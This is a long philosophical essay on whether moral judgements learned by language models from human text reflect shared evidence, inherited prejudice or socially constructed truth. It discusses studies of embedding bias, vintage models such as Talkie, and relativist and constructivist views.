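Averaging removes only the errors on which authors differ. Suppose each author rates how wrong an action is on a scale from 0 to 100, and that

author's rating = true wrongness + shared error + individual error

Individual errors cancel out over many authors if they are independent and average zero, so the mean rating approaches the true wrongness plus the shared error. If the true figure is 80, everybody's upbringing takes off 30 points, and individual errors are typically about 20 points, the average of 10,000 authors' ratings will be within a point of 50. That average is far more precise than any one author's rating, but it is still about 30 points too low.

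Voting can make a shared error worse. If the six weaker players in the chess example had all made the same blunder, a model at normal temperature would still have found the best move 40% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it would have blundered every time.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested something similar in mathematics. Each problem in the training text appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that merely copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%, but the three smaller models did not favour it. When all the errors on a given type of problem followed a single false rule, models of all four sizes gave the correct solution slightly less than half, a shortfall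 Krestnikov attributes to the length of the solutions. One false rule of a different design did receive slightly less probability than the truth, so the consistency of an error does not alone determine the result. But a prejudice that runs through a whole body of writing resembles a false rule more than a random error.

Abreu and colleagues propose that a model can overcome shared misconceptions if people write mostly about what they know. They gave each simulated expert a few areas of knowledge and varied how closely the experts kept to them. With enough experts, the trained model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, and its accuracy was higher when the experts kept more closely to their own areas. A defender of moral text can hope for something similar, since nurses write about dying and prisoners write about prison. But that hope fails where the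 people who knew most about an injury could not write or publish.

A model can also combine what different authors know. In another experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each question required two facts, and no single expert knew both. The trained model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. In ethics, one author might show that lobsters feel pain, while another argues that causing needless pain is wrong whoever feels it. A model could conclude that causing lobsters needless pain is wrong, even if neither author did. This seems to me the most promising way for a model to correct an error that all its authors made, though it needs true premises elsewhere in their writing.

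### Inherited morals

Most people inherit their morals, so the objection that a model's morals are merely inherited would apply to people too. McGrath (2023), in a summary of *Moral Knowledge*, defends the Moral Inheritance View, on which one way to gain moral knowledge is to adopt the beliefs of the people around us, as we naturally tend to do. Someone who learns in this way that cruelty is wrong can know it without being able to say why. McGrath is writing about people, and extending her view to models is again a reconstruction. If people can learn right from wrong by absorbing what their community believes, then learning from that community's writing does not by itself disqualify a model.

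The comparison holds only up to a point, because people also suffer, act and see what happens next. McGrath gives experience four roles in moral knowledge. It enables some moral beliefs, triggers others, confirms or disconfirms them, and sensitises our judgement until it is reliable enough to produce knowledge. Parents who inherited a belief in harsh discipline can remember how it felt and see what it does to their children. A model that has only read about discipline can do neither. Post-training does give it feedback, but much of that is ratings from people who inherited the same morals.

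Text can give a model evidence for or against a moral view. In McGrath's example, someone thinks that a practice is seriously wrong and that her neighbour is a good person who would never do it. When she learns that the neighbour does it, she may reasonably become less sure that it is wrong. A model could draw the same inference from a biography. But McGrath points out that such evidence is misleading when otherwise decent people take part in a wrong that their society does not recognise. Moral text describes a great many people like that.

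Kornblith, in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, objects that inheritance does not explain how anyone first came to have moral knowledge. People may be born with a capacity to recognise some moral features. If the person serving a pie takes a much larger slice for himself, the other diners see at once that this is unfair. Kornblith thinks McGrath's arguments leave open whether we have such a capacity, and he looks to psychology for an answer. He cites a study in which capuchin monkeys punished others that had more than they did.

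An inborn capacity of this kind would help the shared-evidence view, which has to explain why individual authors are credible. The first people to call something unfair would be like the woman in the pub if she really saw the burglar climb out. But such a capacity would also weaken the comparison between people and models, because a person could check an inherited belief against an inborn sense of fairness, while a model may have only other people's reports.

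A child who learns from her parents that stealing is wrong may well know that it is, but she is not an extra witness to the fact. Even if a language model learned it from human text in exactly the same way, it would not be an extra witness either.

### Whether convergence reaches beyond the text

A different argument starts from the internal workings of models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that as neural networks become larger and more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if they learned from different kinds of data, because all the data come from the same reality. The researchers compared which pictures a vision model treated as most alike with which captions of those pictures a language model treated as most alike. Better language models matched the vision models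 more closely, but the best match was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether this was strong or weak.

Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued in 2026 that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures just because they are larger. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though vision and language models still tended to place the same items close together.

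If the hypothesis is right about pictures and words, that is because a photograph and its caption record the same scene independently. Morality has no obvious counterpart to the photograph, a record made independently of what people write. Yu and colleagues found that models from both Western and Chinese developers distinguish moral concerns in ways that fit how people label everyday writing on Reddit, but all these models learned from text. We would expect them to converge if they had learned the structure of human moral opinion, whether or not that opinion is correct.

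A model can also represent morality without getting it right. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compared the internal directions that correspond to different moral concerns in models from the OLMo family. Their average similarity was 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. When the study grouped moral content without using labels, it mainly found the component these directions share, which marks content as morally significant. A model could mark slavery as morally significant and still approve of it.

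Moral text in a second language may be the closest thing to an independent witness. Farid and colleagues traced moral reasoning in different languages to different, often local, training texts, yet found that the reasoning had a similar structure. They conclude that models can share moral reasoning without sharing the evidence it came from. This would support treating human moral text as shared evidence if separate societies had reached similar morals independently, which is a question for historians. But all the languages in a model share one network, which may carry a pattern from English into the others, and even the local texts retained some English-speaking influence.

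### Moral labels without a teacher

If pretraining really does pass on moral knowledge, it should be possible to draw that knowledge out without telling the model what to say. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei attempt this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, using a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. The method starts with a few moral claims and labels them true or false at random. It then labels more claims and revises earlier labels, looking for a set in which each label is easy to predict from the rest. The quantity it tries to maximise is the sum, over all the claims, of

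log P(this claim's label, given the claim and all the other labelled claims)

The pretrained model supplies the probabilities. The method also removes contradictions, such as labels that rank A above B and B above A.

Alizadeh and colleagues applied this to four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. For every model, at least 81% of the labels matched the human ones on 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements. On everyday moral cases from a second benchmark, ETHICS, Mistral 7B was 67% accurate when it answered directly and 96% accurate with the coherence method. The smallest Llama model improved from 65% to 86%. Both reached only 60% on comparisons of how pleasant two outcomes were.

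The third test is the most relevant to prejudice. It combined statements from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities to make sentences such as "women have the right to equal pay". When asked directly, the pretrained models made errors in 11.97% of cases and the chat versions in 9.85%. With the coherence method, the error rate was 4.1%. One explanation is that human text contains a general principle of equal rights along with scattered exceptions to it, and that coherence favours the principle. But labelling every statement "true" would produce no errors on this test, and identical labels are easy to predict from one another, so some of the improvement may come from a preference for uniform answers.

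Coherence cannot distinguish truth from a consistent prejudice. Imagine a model trained only on the literature of a caste society, whose authors all hold that the lower caste may not own land, testify in court or refuse an order. The method would give this caste code a high score, because each judgement is easy to predict from the others and none contradicts another. The score depends on what the model can predict, which depends on its training text. The benchmarks do not provide an independent check, because their answer keys are also human judgements.

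McGrath makes a similar criticism of *reflective equilibrium*, the practice of adjusting moral principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. Phillips illustrates her point with someone who starts out believing in a duty to kill at random now and then. Making the person's other beliefs fit this one would not justify them. McGrath concludes that the process should begin with judgements that already have something in their favour. Phillips is more sympathetic, and suggests that a society that reasons this way may be justified in its moral views even if, by bad luck, its starting points are wrong. Even on his account, coherence does not show that the starting points are true, because a justified view can still be mistaken.

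### The same verdict for different reasons

If models had absorbed human moral evidence, we would expect them to give human reasons as well as human verdicts. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% or 89% of the 500 cases. For three of the five types of case, people and models also chose reasons for their verdicts from a fixed list, and they agreed less on the reasons than on the verdicts.

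In one case, a driver was supposed to pay cash at a toll booth but refused because the car was stolen. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators labeled it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labeled it morally wrong. The same difference appeared across the cases about duties and excuses. People's most common choice was "irrelevant", at 37.9%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. People also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle in these cases, and the models cited it much less.

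| Agreement about grounds | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles in cases about duties | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| What is wrong with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Grounds in cases about justice | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The first two rows give the number of principles that both chose, divided by the number that either chose. The last two give the proportion of pairs that made the same choice.

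These figures are weaker evidence against the shared-evidence view than they might seem. People often disagreed with each other about the grounds, and a person and a model agreed almost as much as two people did. A model's stated grounds may also differ from what produced its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge.

The leading models' agreement with each other is more striking. Averaging could explain it, since models that always report the majority view will vary less than the people who make up the majority. But then the grounds the models used most often should also be the ones people used most often, and in the cases about duties they were not. Perhaps post-training taught the models to look for wrongdoing. Or perhaps the annotators, five people from a broadly Central European background, reason differently from the much larger population whose writing the models learned from.

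## The case that human moral text transmits prejudice

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan showed in *Science* that a computer can pick up human prejudices just from which words people use near each other. They adapted a psychology test in which people sort words by pressing keys. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Many Americans are also quicker when typically white names, rather than typically Black ones, share a key with pleasant words.

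Caliskan and colleagues replaced the people with *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words found in similar company get similar lists. They scored each word by

average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

A word's score is its average similarity to pleasant words like "joy" minus its average similarity to unpleasant words like "filth". If "daisy" had averages of 0.30 and 0.10, it would score 0.20, and if "wasp" had 0.10 and 0.25, it would score −0.15. The test takes the difference between the average scores of two groups, such as flowers and insects, and divides it by the standard deviation of all the scores, so the result is at most about 2. With embeddings made from a large crawl of the web, the result was 1.50 for flowers over insects and 1.41 for white names over Black names. A similar score for the names of 50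 occupations, using female and male words instead of pleasant and unpleasant ones, had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

The same procedure therefore recovers a harmless liking for flowers, an accurate picture of the job market and a racial prejudice, and we can't tell from the numbers which is which. An accurate association can also result from prejudice. For example, there were few women engineers partly because employers preferred men.

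Two years later, Sophie Jentzsch, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues applied a similar method to moral questions. They compared the embedding of a question such as "Should I kill people?" with those of "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". The method rated killing people as wrong and killing time as acceptable. Their title copied that of Caliskan and colleagues but replaced "biases" with "moral choices", so nearly the same measurement has served as evidence both that text contains prejudice and that it contains morality. When the group later trained their system on text from different periods between 1510 and 2009, its moral scores changed with the period. They also noticed that describing the victims with pleasant adjectives improved the score for harming people, which suggests that the method partly measures how pleasant a sentence sounds.

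*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) uses separate word embeddings for each decade to trace how writers regarded slavery and democracy. It checks the method against the moral ratings of living people, but those ratings can't show how people felt in 1800.

### Whose writing a model reads

Averaging removes only the errors on which authors differ, so the case for prejudice depends on authors mostly sharing the same prejudices. One reason to expect this is that the people who got into print had similar interests.

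Suppose a village has 100 landowners and 900 labourers, and that 90% of the landowners but only 10% of the labourers approve of flogging poachers. Overall, 18% of the village approves. If half of the landowners but only 1% of the labourers publish their opinions, about 78% of the published opinions are in favour. Every author is sincere, but a model that learned from all of them would overestimate the village's support for flogging, and at a low temperature it would approve of flogging every time.

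Selection continues after publication, since libraries keep only some of what people print and scan only some of what they keep. This is easy to see in *vintage models*, language models trained only on text written before a set date, because their builders often publish the sources of the text. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three such models on Polish print from 1800 to 1918. About 79% of the text comes from one digital library, the Jagiellonian, and 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals. Most of these documents came out in Austria-Hungary, chiefly in Kraków and Lwów, and under a quarter in the Russian Empire.

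*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text is books from Harvard's library, and 0.07% is the proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where servants and labourers appeared as witnesses and defendants.

A model can take on the social position of the people who wrote its training text. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes asking 70 copies of a vintage model called Talkie about their age, work and home. In their answers, the copies were overwhelmingly male, surprisingly often lived in London, and had professions including physician, journalist and gentleman.

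Changes in what a collection contains can also look like changes in what people thought. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (2015) found that technical terms became more frequent in the full English collection through the 1980s, but in fiction they stayed rare and, apart from "computer", fairly stable. Anyone who treated the full collection as representative of the public would have concluded that ordinary people's writing was becoming more technical.

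### One answer for many countries

Modern training text also overrepresents English. English made up about 93% of the words in the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, although only about one person in twenty speaks it as a first language. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to survey questions with those of people around the world. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that this skew towards the values of rich Western societies may persist in multilingual models.

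In 2025, Hadi Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether language models reflect how moral opinion differs between countries. They used the World Values Survey and a Pew Research Center survey, which ask people how acceptable they find things like divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The models' scores varied less from country to country than the survey answers did, and the models often grouped the wrong countries together.

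That result may not hold for newer models. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) gives a model a country, a year and a question from such a survey, for example whether people in Argentina in 2017 thought homosexuality justifiable. The model estimates what share of the population would choose each point on a scale from 1 to 10. The estimates were accurate across countries but unreliable across time.

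*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) surveyed people in India, Kenya and Nigeria about whether they associated various roles with men or women. Models reproduced the local pattern when asked about it directly, but favoured men when generating media in local languages. The models had evidently learned about local views from text without adopting them as their default.

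Flattening moral differences between countries does not by itself show that a model's morals are prejudiced. If countries differ about homosexuality because people in some of them are prejudiced against gay people, a model that gives the same moral verdict everywhere may be right everywhere. But if the model learned that verdict mainly from English text, giving it everywhere is not evidence that people in other countries have reached it too.

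### Objections to learning ethics from text

In 2022, Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the whole project of learning ethical judgements from text. Their main target was Delphi, a system that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had trained on the roughly 1.7 million judgements in the Commonsense Norm Bank. Delphi took a short description of an act and replied that it was wrong, okay or expected.

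Talat and colleagues objected that crowdworkers' answers describe what some people think, whereas Delphi's replies read as statements of what is right. Averaging those answers hides disagreement and turns the majority's view into a norm. A one-line description of an act also leaves out circumstances that may decide whether it is wrong. A trained model keeps the values in its data while people go on arguing and changing their minds, and nobody can hold it to account for its judgements as they could a person.

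A description of opinion can still be evidence about its subject. We can learn about medicine from a survey of doctors' opinions because doctors have examined patients. So this part of the criticism depends on whether the people surveyed were in a position to know.

Averaging is a more serious problem, because the minority may be the people the act harms. A landowner who thinks flogging is fair has a reason to go on thinking so, whereas a doctor gains nothing from misjudging which drug works. Language models learn from arguments and stories as well as verdicts, which gives them an advantage over Delphi, but only if the arguments affect the verdicts they give.

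### Training models on the past

If text passes on the prejudices of its time, models trained on different periods should have different prejudices. In 2024, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues provided an early set of such models through ProgressGym, a project meant to help AI systems follow and even forecast moral progress. They further trained copies of Llama 3, a modern model, on text from each of nine centuries, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. But Llama 3's original training data already covered later events such as the abolition of slavery and women gaining the vote, and further training does not reliably erase such knowledge.

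Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, used 593 popular novels to retrain three modern language models, separately for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They then had the models complete sentences about people in certain roles. When the sentence introduced the CEO of a company where the narrator had an interview, the version of Llama 3 trained on novels from the 1950s made the CEO a woman in 8% of its answers, and the version for the 2010s did so in 22%. When the sentence was about someone defacing a monument, the share of answers in which the culprit was a Muslim rose from 22% to 48%.

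The change in CEOs reflects a real increase in women running companies, while the change in vandals looks more like prejudice. As with the word embeddings, the method detects both kinds of change but does not distinguish them.

These trends are also less certain than the end points suggest, because each percentage comes from only 50 answers. Madhusudan and colleagues think the attacks of 11 September 2001 probably explain why the figure for Muslims rose from 26% in the 1990s to 38% in the 2000s. That rise amounts to six answers, and the figure had already been 36% in the 1980s.

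The novels can't account for everything in the answers, either. According to the same study, the role of CEO did not occur in the novels from the 1950s. The modern model's knowledge of the job must therefore predate its retraining on them, and the novels could only have affected its picture of who would hold it. Still, retraining on the same books made models from three companies answer more alike. On average, all three made a nurse a woman in about 70% of their answers. The study covered associations of this sort, not moral verdicts.

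Training a model from scratch on old text keeps out most later knowledge. Besides the English and Polish models, there is one in Classical Chinese, described in *Lüshi-1840* (2026).

In one of two tests for prejudice, Kocur gave the Polish models the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" to continue. The middle-sized model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the period's antisemitism. The largest imitated a demographic study, with invented figures that put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province of 82,000.

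A phrase like that makes a prejudiced continuation more likely, so Kocur also used neutral openings from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model mentioned such a group in 320 of 2,577 continuations, or about 12%. Kocur read 32 of the 320 and judged three prejudiced. At that rate, only about 1% of all continuations of the neutral openings would be prejudiced, but this is a rough estimate because the sample is small. When five modern language models judged an earlier selection, the highest rate of prejudice they found was about six times the lowest.

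The Polish models learned antisemitism from their training text, but most of what they write has nothing to do with it. A low overall rate of antisemitic output is little reassurance to someone who asks about Jews, because the prejudice is concentrated in the answers to such questions.

### Talkie's moral verdicts

Talkie has produced more direct moral verdicts. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. With 13 billion parameters, it was the largest vintage model they knew of.

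Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used Talkie in an experiment on living people, who thought less well of the morals of a century ago after talking to it. For this they needed Talkie's views on questions that made sense both in 1930 and today. They chose twelve from old opinion surveys, eight of them from the polling company Gallup and four from the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972. The questions concerned:

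- married women's paid work, and women in high political office;
- contraception, abortion and sex before marriage;
- marriage between people of different races, same-sex relations, and the employment of an openly gay teacher;
- the death penalty, euthanasia, spanking, and police permits for buying guns.

Yakura and colleagues rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence with no moral words. In 1936, for example, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The new version described a married woman taking a paying job in that situation and ended at "is". The team first prompted the model for a one-word judgement to complete the sentence, then inserted that word and prompted it for a reason of at most twelve words. They drew 25 answers to each question and chose one to represent the model, preferring coherent answers and, among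 those, the most frequent verdict.

In Talkie's chosen answers, the death penalty for murder was "justifiable", and so was spanking, because it keeps a child from doing worse. Interracial marriage was described as "unsuccessful", on the ground that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". Yakura and colleagues gave the same sentences to GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, and it gave the opposite answer on ten of the twelve questions.

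If each question has the same right answer in every period, then one of the two models is wrong on each of those ten questions. At most 14 of their 24 verdicts can therefore be right, which gives an average accuracy of at most 58%. One model could still be right nearly every time. Most readers today will think it is GPT-5.5, but their agreement is weak evidence because they grew up with much the same modern opinions that GPT-5.5 learned from.

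The figure of ten in twelve greatly overstates how far the two periods disagree about morality in general. Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions, and they took the General Social Survey questions from a list of items on which opinion had changed most. GPT-5.5 had also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so they restricted it to two choices. Some questions may also have had different right answers in 1930. For instance, sex before marriage carried greater risks when contraception was less reliable.

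Talkie's verdicts may not match what people thought at the time. Talkie took the majority's side on five of the eight Gallup questions, and random guessing would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls are also later than Talkie's text, and the 1962 abortion poll asked about particular cases, while Talkie's sentence was general. Yakura and colleagues treat the comparison as a check on whether Talkie sounds like its period, since the General Social Survey did not exist in the 1930s and Gallup only began polling in 1935.

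It can be hard to get a verdict at all. When the sentence began "For a woman to end a pregnancy", Talkie continued it as if it were about childbirth, and Yakura and colleagues had to reword it. "Unsuccessful", applied to a marriage, is strictly a prediction rather than a moral judgement. Talat and colleagues objected that a moral question loses its context when it becomes a single line, and these are examples. On euthanasia and spanking, some answers approved and others disapproved, so the single verdict chosen for each leaves out the disagreement.

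### How much of Talkie comes from its period

Modern models helped to train the chat version of Talkie. Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies, and finally trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. An earlier, smaller Talkie wrote in the style of internet lists after this process.

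*Time Machine Experiments* is inconsistent about which version of Talkie gave the verdicts. The appendix on collecting them describes a model with no instruction tuning, while another appendix calls the system instruction-tuned. If the verdicts came from the instruction-tuned version, Claude's influence probably made them more modern. Later text that leaked into the training data, from which Talkie learned some facts about the Second World War and the United Nations, probably did too, so neither would explain why Talkie's views are so old-fashioned.

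The old books chosen for post-training are a separate influence, since they include etiquette manuals, which teach propriety. The historian who writes Res Obscura thinks these books made Talkie's conversation more like polite late Victorian talk. When he asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. Its verdicts are therefore better read as a blend of views from about a century of print than as the opinions of 1930.

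Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM's post-training. Every answer they trained it on could use only words from a passage written before 1914 and a short list of words like "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers. They then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions for nearly 288,000 more, though a modern model filtered the results. Their tests cover language understanding and knowledge of historical events. A model tuned this way would be a useful second witness to the moral views in old text.

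Poor transcriptions are another problem. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie is also much less capable than GPT-5.5. A weak model might learn the common opinions of its period but miss the more difficult arguments against them, which would make its verdicts more conventional than the books it was trained on.

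Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on recent web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation, which allows a fairer comparison. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the models' public download page, describes the twin as intended for controlled comparisons. Talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

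*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the twins fit the writing of 1831 to 1930. Where a model had to supply a missing phrase or sentence, Talkie preferred the authentic one 39.5% of the time, and its twin did so 18.2% of the time. The twins have the same design and computation, so the training text is the obvious explanation.

Those comparisons are about ability and period style rather than morals. Yakura and colleagues recommend the twin as a closer control for future experiments, because GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in size, style and how it was trained, as well as in its training text. Some of GPT-5.5's verdicts may come from post-training, for example. If the twin also disagreed with Talkie on most of the twelve questions, it would be hard to explain the disagreement by anything but the text.

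### Abolitionists on the same shelves

Even a perfect comparison of that kind would show only that text passes on the outlook of its period. A model trained on chemistry books from before 1770 would explain fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. It would be repeating the books' error, but the same books also recorded observations that later chemists used to correct it. Old moral writing could likewise reach wrong verdicts and still contain good evidence. But chemists could settle the question by experiment, and it is not obvious what takes the place of experiments in ethics.

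Writing from the period contains arguments against its prejudices as well as the prejudices themselves. Frederick Douglass published the story of his life in slavery in 1845, and John Stuart Mill published *The Subjection of Women* in 1869. Underwood and colleagues give a less famous example. In 1882 a British government report on education in India credited the British politician Thomas Macaulay with English education there. In 1922 the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu replied that Indians had led the way, and had founded the Hindu College well before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A model trained on text from before 1931 could have learned from both, but asking only for its most likely one-word verdict discards the view of whichever side published less.

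Mill made this section's argument himself. He wrote that men knew very little about women's real nature, because women had every reason to tell men what they wanted to hear and had been brought up to please them. On his account, nearly all the testimony on the subject came from men, who had an interest in the matter, or from women under their power. Anyone who learned from the whole library, including Mill's work, would have had a reason to distrust much of the rest.

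Some evidence suggests that Talkie absorbed principles that conflict with its own verdicts. People who talked to it in the experiment often pointed out that its answers supported equality in the abstract but denied it to particular groups. Alizadeh and colleagues' method of finding moral labels that fit together might resolve some of these conflicts in favour of equality, but it might also resolve them by restricting the principle to white men, as many people of the time did.

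The obvious reply is that we pick out Mill and Douglass because we agree with them. Slavery's defenders wrote learned books too, and a Southern reader in 1850 could have chosen those as the moral insight of the age and dismissed the abolitionists as fanatics. To avoid choosing writers this way, we need a reason to prefer one side that does not depend on already knowing who was right.

Defenders of slavery often claimed that enslaved people were well treated. In *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), Theodore Weld, working with Angelina and Sarah Grimké, collected evidence against this from the slaveholders' own newspapers. Owners who advertised for runaways described them by their scars, brands and missing teeth. These owners had no wish to discredit slavery, and they had to describe the injuries accurately for the runaways to be identified, so their advertisements were good evidence against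 their own side.

Moral text is less able to correct prejudices that do not depend on a false claim anyone can check. Someone who thinks that sex before marriage is wrong in itself need not be mistaken about any fact, and no newspaper advertisement would refute him. Moral text can correct itself most easily where people have been wrong about what happens to the victims and somebody has recorded what happened.

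Another limit of comparing periods is that it reveals only the prejudices that one period has given up, and Yakura and colleagues used survey questions on which people had disagreed. Talkie's defence of the death penalty presupposes that murder is dreadful, and GPT-5.5 would surely also call murder dreadful. That agreement may reflect something that people in both periods understood. But people in both periods have also mostly thought it acceptable to kill animals for food, and if they were wrong about that, Talkie and its modern twin would probably both repeat the mistake.

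## The case that moral text helps make moral claims true

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses the example of a stone to illustrate the difference between objective facts and facts that depend on us. Ten jewellers who believe that the stone is made of carbon could all be mistaken. But if everyone thinks it is worth $1,000, then that is roughly what it is worth, because a price depends on what people think. To ask whether moral text reflects shared evidence or shared bias is to ask whether the text depends on the truth. That question makes sense only if the truth is something other than what the writers happen to think, so it treats right and wrong like the stone's composition rather than its price.

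That is why Dietrich and Spiekermann exclude views on which people's opinions determine which opinion is correct, including the view that the result of a vote is correct by definition. But their footnote mentions only *actual* opinions, so the model may still apply if moral truth depends on what people would think under better conditions.

Suppose a dying man asks his daughter never to sell the family house, and she promises. A year after his death, she sells it to buy a better car. Suppose also that nearly all language models generate the answer that she did wrong.

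On any view, part of this case resembles the price of the diamond. If everyone in the daughter's town understands such promises to lapse after a year of mourning, she has not broken hers. Stories, sermons and letters help create that understanding, so they help determine what she promised. A moral realist can accept this and add that breaking a promise is wrong whatever anyone thinks, which is the claim in dispute.

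### Relativism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes relativism as the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. "She did wrong" may be true relative to one society's moral code and false relative to another's, just as a sale may be legal in one country and illegal in the next. On this view, a society's moral text is good evidence of its code, as its court judgments are of its law, but there is no further moral truth for the text to be evidence of.

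Text can misrepresent a society's code even on the simplest version, where the code is whatever most members accept. In the imaginary village of landowners and labourers, most people opposed flogging poachers but most published opinions favoured it. Flogging would be wrong relative to that village's code, but a model that learned from its publications would treat it as right.

When a model is trained on text from many societies, it is also unclear whose moral code its answers reflect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, describes versions of the Moral Machine experiment in which models were asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Their answers changed with the language of the prompt, and matched human answers well in some languages and poorly in others. Larger models came close to people's overall preferences but followed them almost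 without exception, while people's answers were more mixed. If 60% of a society would blame the daughter, a model that blames her every time makes the society's code look more settled than it is.

A relativist can also say that when Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposite verdicts on a question, both were right, each relative to its own period. One of them must be wrong only if the right answer was the same in both periods, and a relativist can deny that it was. The two models would then disagree no more than two people who report different weather in different cities. Critics of relativism object that people who argue about interracial marriage do seem to disagree.

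A more careful relativist distinguishes what people think their code requires from what its fundamental standards imply. On this view, a whole society can be wrong about its own morality. Before the American Civil War, opponents of slavery could argue from values that many slaveholders professed, and moral text that recorded both those values and the practice of slavery was evidence against slavery.

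But the fundamental standards may have come from a bargain in which a few people held power over everyone else. The weaker members may have been prudent to accept it, but a dissident can reasonably ask why they should be bound by it. One reply is that a society's standards have authority if its reasonable and well-informed members would accept them. But it is hard to explain why only members' acceptance should matter, and a relativist who requires everyone's acceptance holds a view close to constructivism.

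### Constructivism

Constructivists hold that moral truth depends on what people would agree to under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes several versions. In one, T. M. Scanlon asks us to imagine people seeking an "informed, unforced, general agreement" on principles to live by. In his view, an act is wrong if it violates the principles that none of them could reasonably reject.

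The dying could reasonably reject a principle that lets people break promises to them whenever they like, because it would leave them unable to rely on anyone's word. But a daughter who has to sell the house to pay for her child's operation could also reasonably reject a principle that such promises bind no matter what. So under Scanlon's test, it is probably wrong to sell the house for a better car but permissible to sell it for the operation.

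Moral text is useful evidence because it records the objections that people in each position have raised. This evidence is partial because the writers were not always informed or free from pressure, and people at a deathbed are under unusual pressure. In George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, the ailing Edward Casaubon asks his young wife Dorothea to promise to carry out his wishes after his death, without telling her what they are. She decides, with dread, to agree, but he dies before she can tell him. A model trained on *Middlemarch* as well as funeral speeches has some evidence that such promises can be unfair to the living. We cannot tell from its one-word verdict on the sale of the house whether it used that evidence.

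On Scanlon's account, a hypothetical agreement makes moral claims true, and nobody has to write it down, so the text doesn't help make them true. Text has a larger part in views that start from what people actually value. David Copp holds that the true moral standards are those a society would be rational to choose, given its needs, values and circumstances. If centuries of writing have taught a society to value keeping faith with the dead, its choice must take that value into account. The text is then both a cause of the models' verdict and part of why the verdict is true. This seems to me the best case for the view that moral text helps make moral claims true, though the text helps indirectly, through the values it has formed.

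Onora O'Neill, a constructivist, thinks that we learn what reason requires by exposing our claims to free and critical debate, and that reason's authority has grown over time along with tolerance and mutual recognition. Written argument is a large part of that debate. But on this account, censored or one-sided writing would have less authority, however much of it there was.

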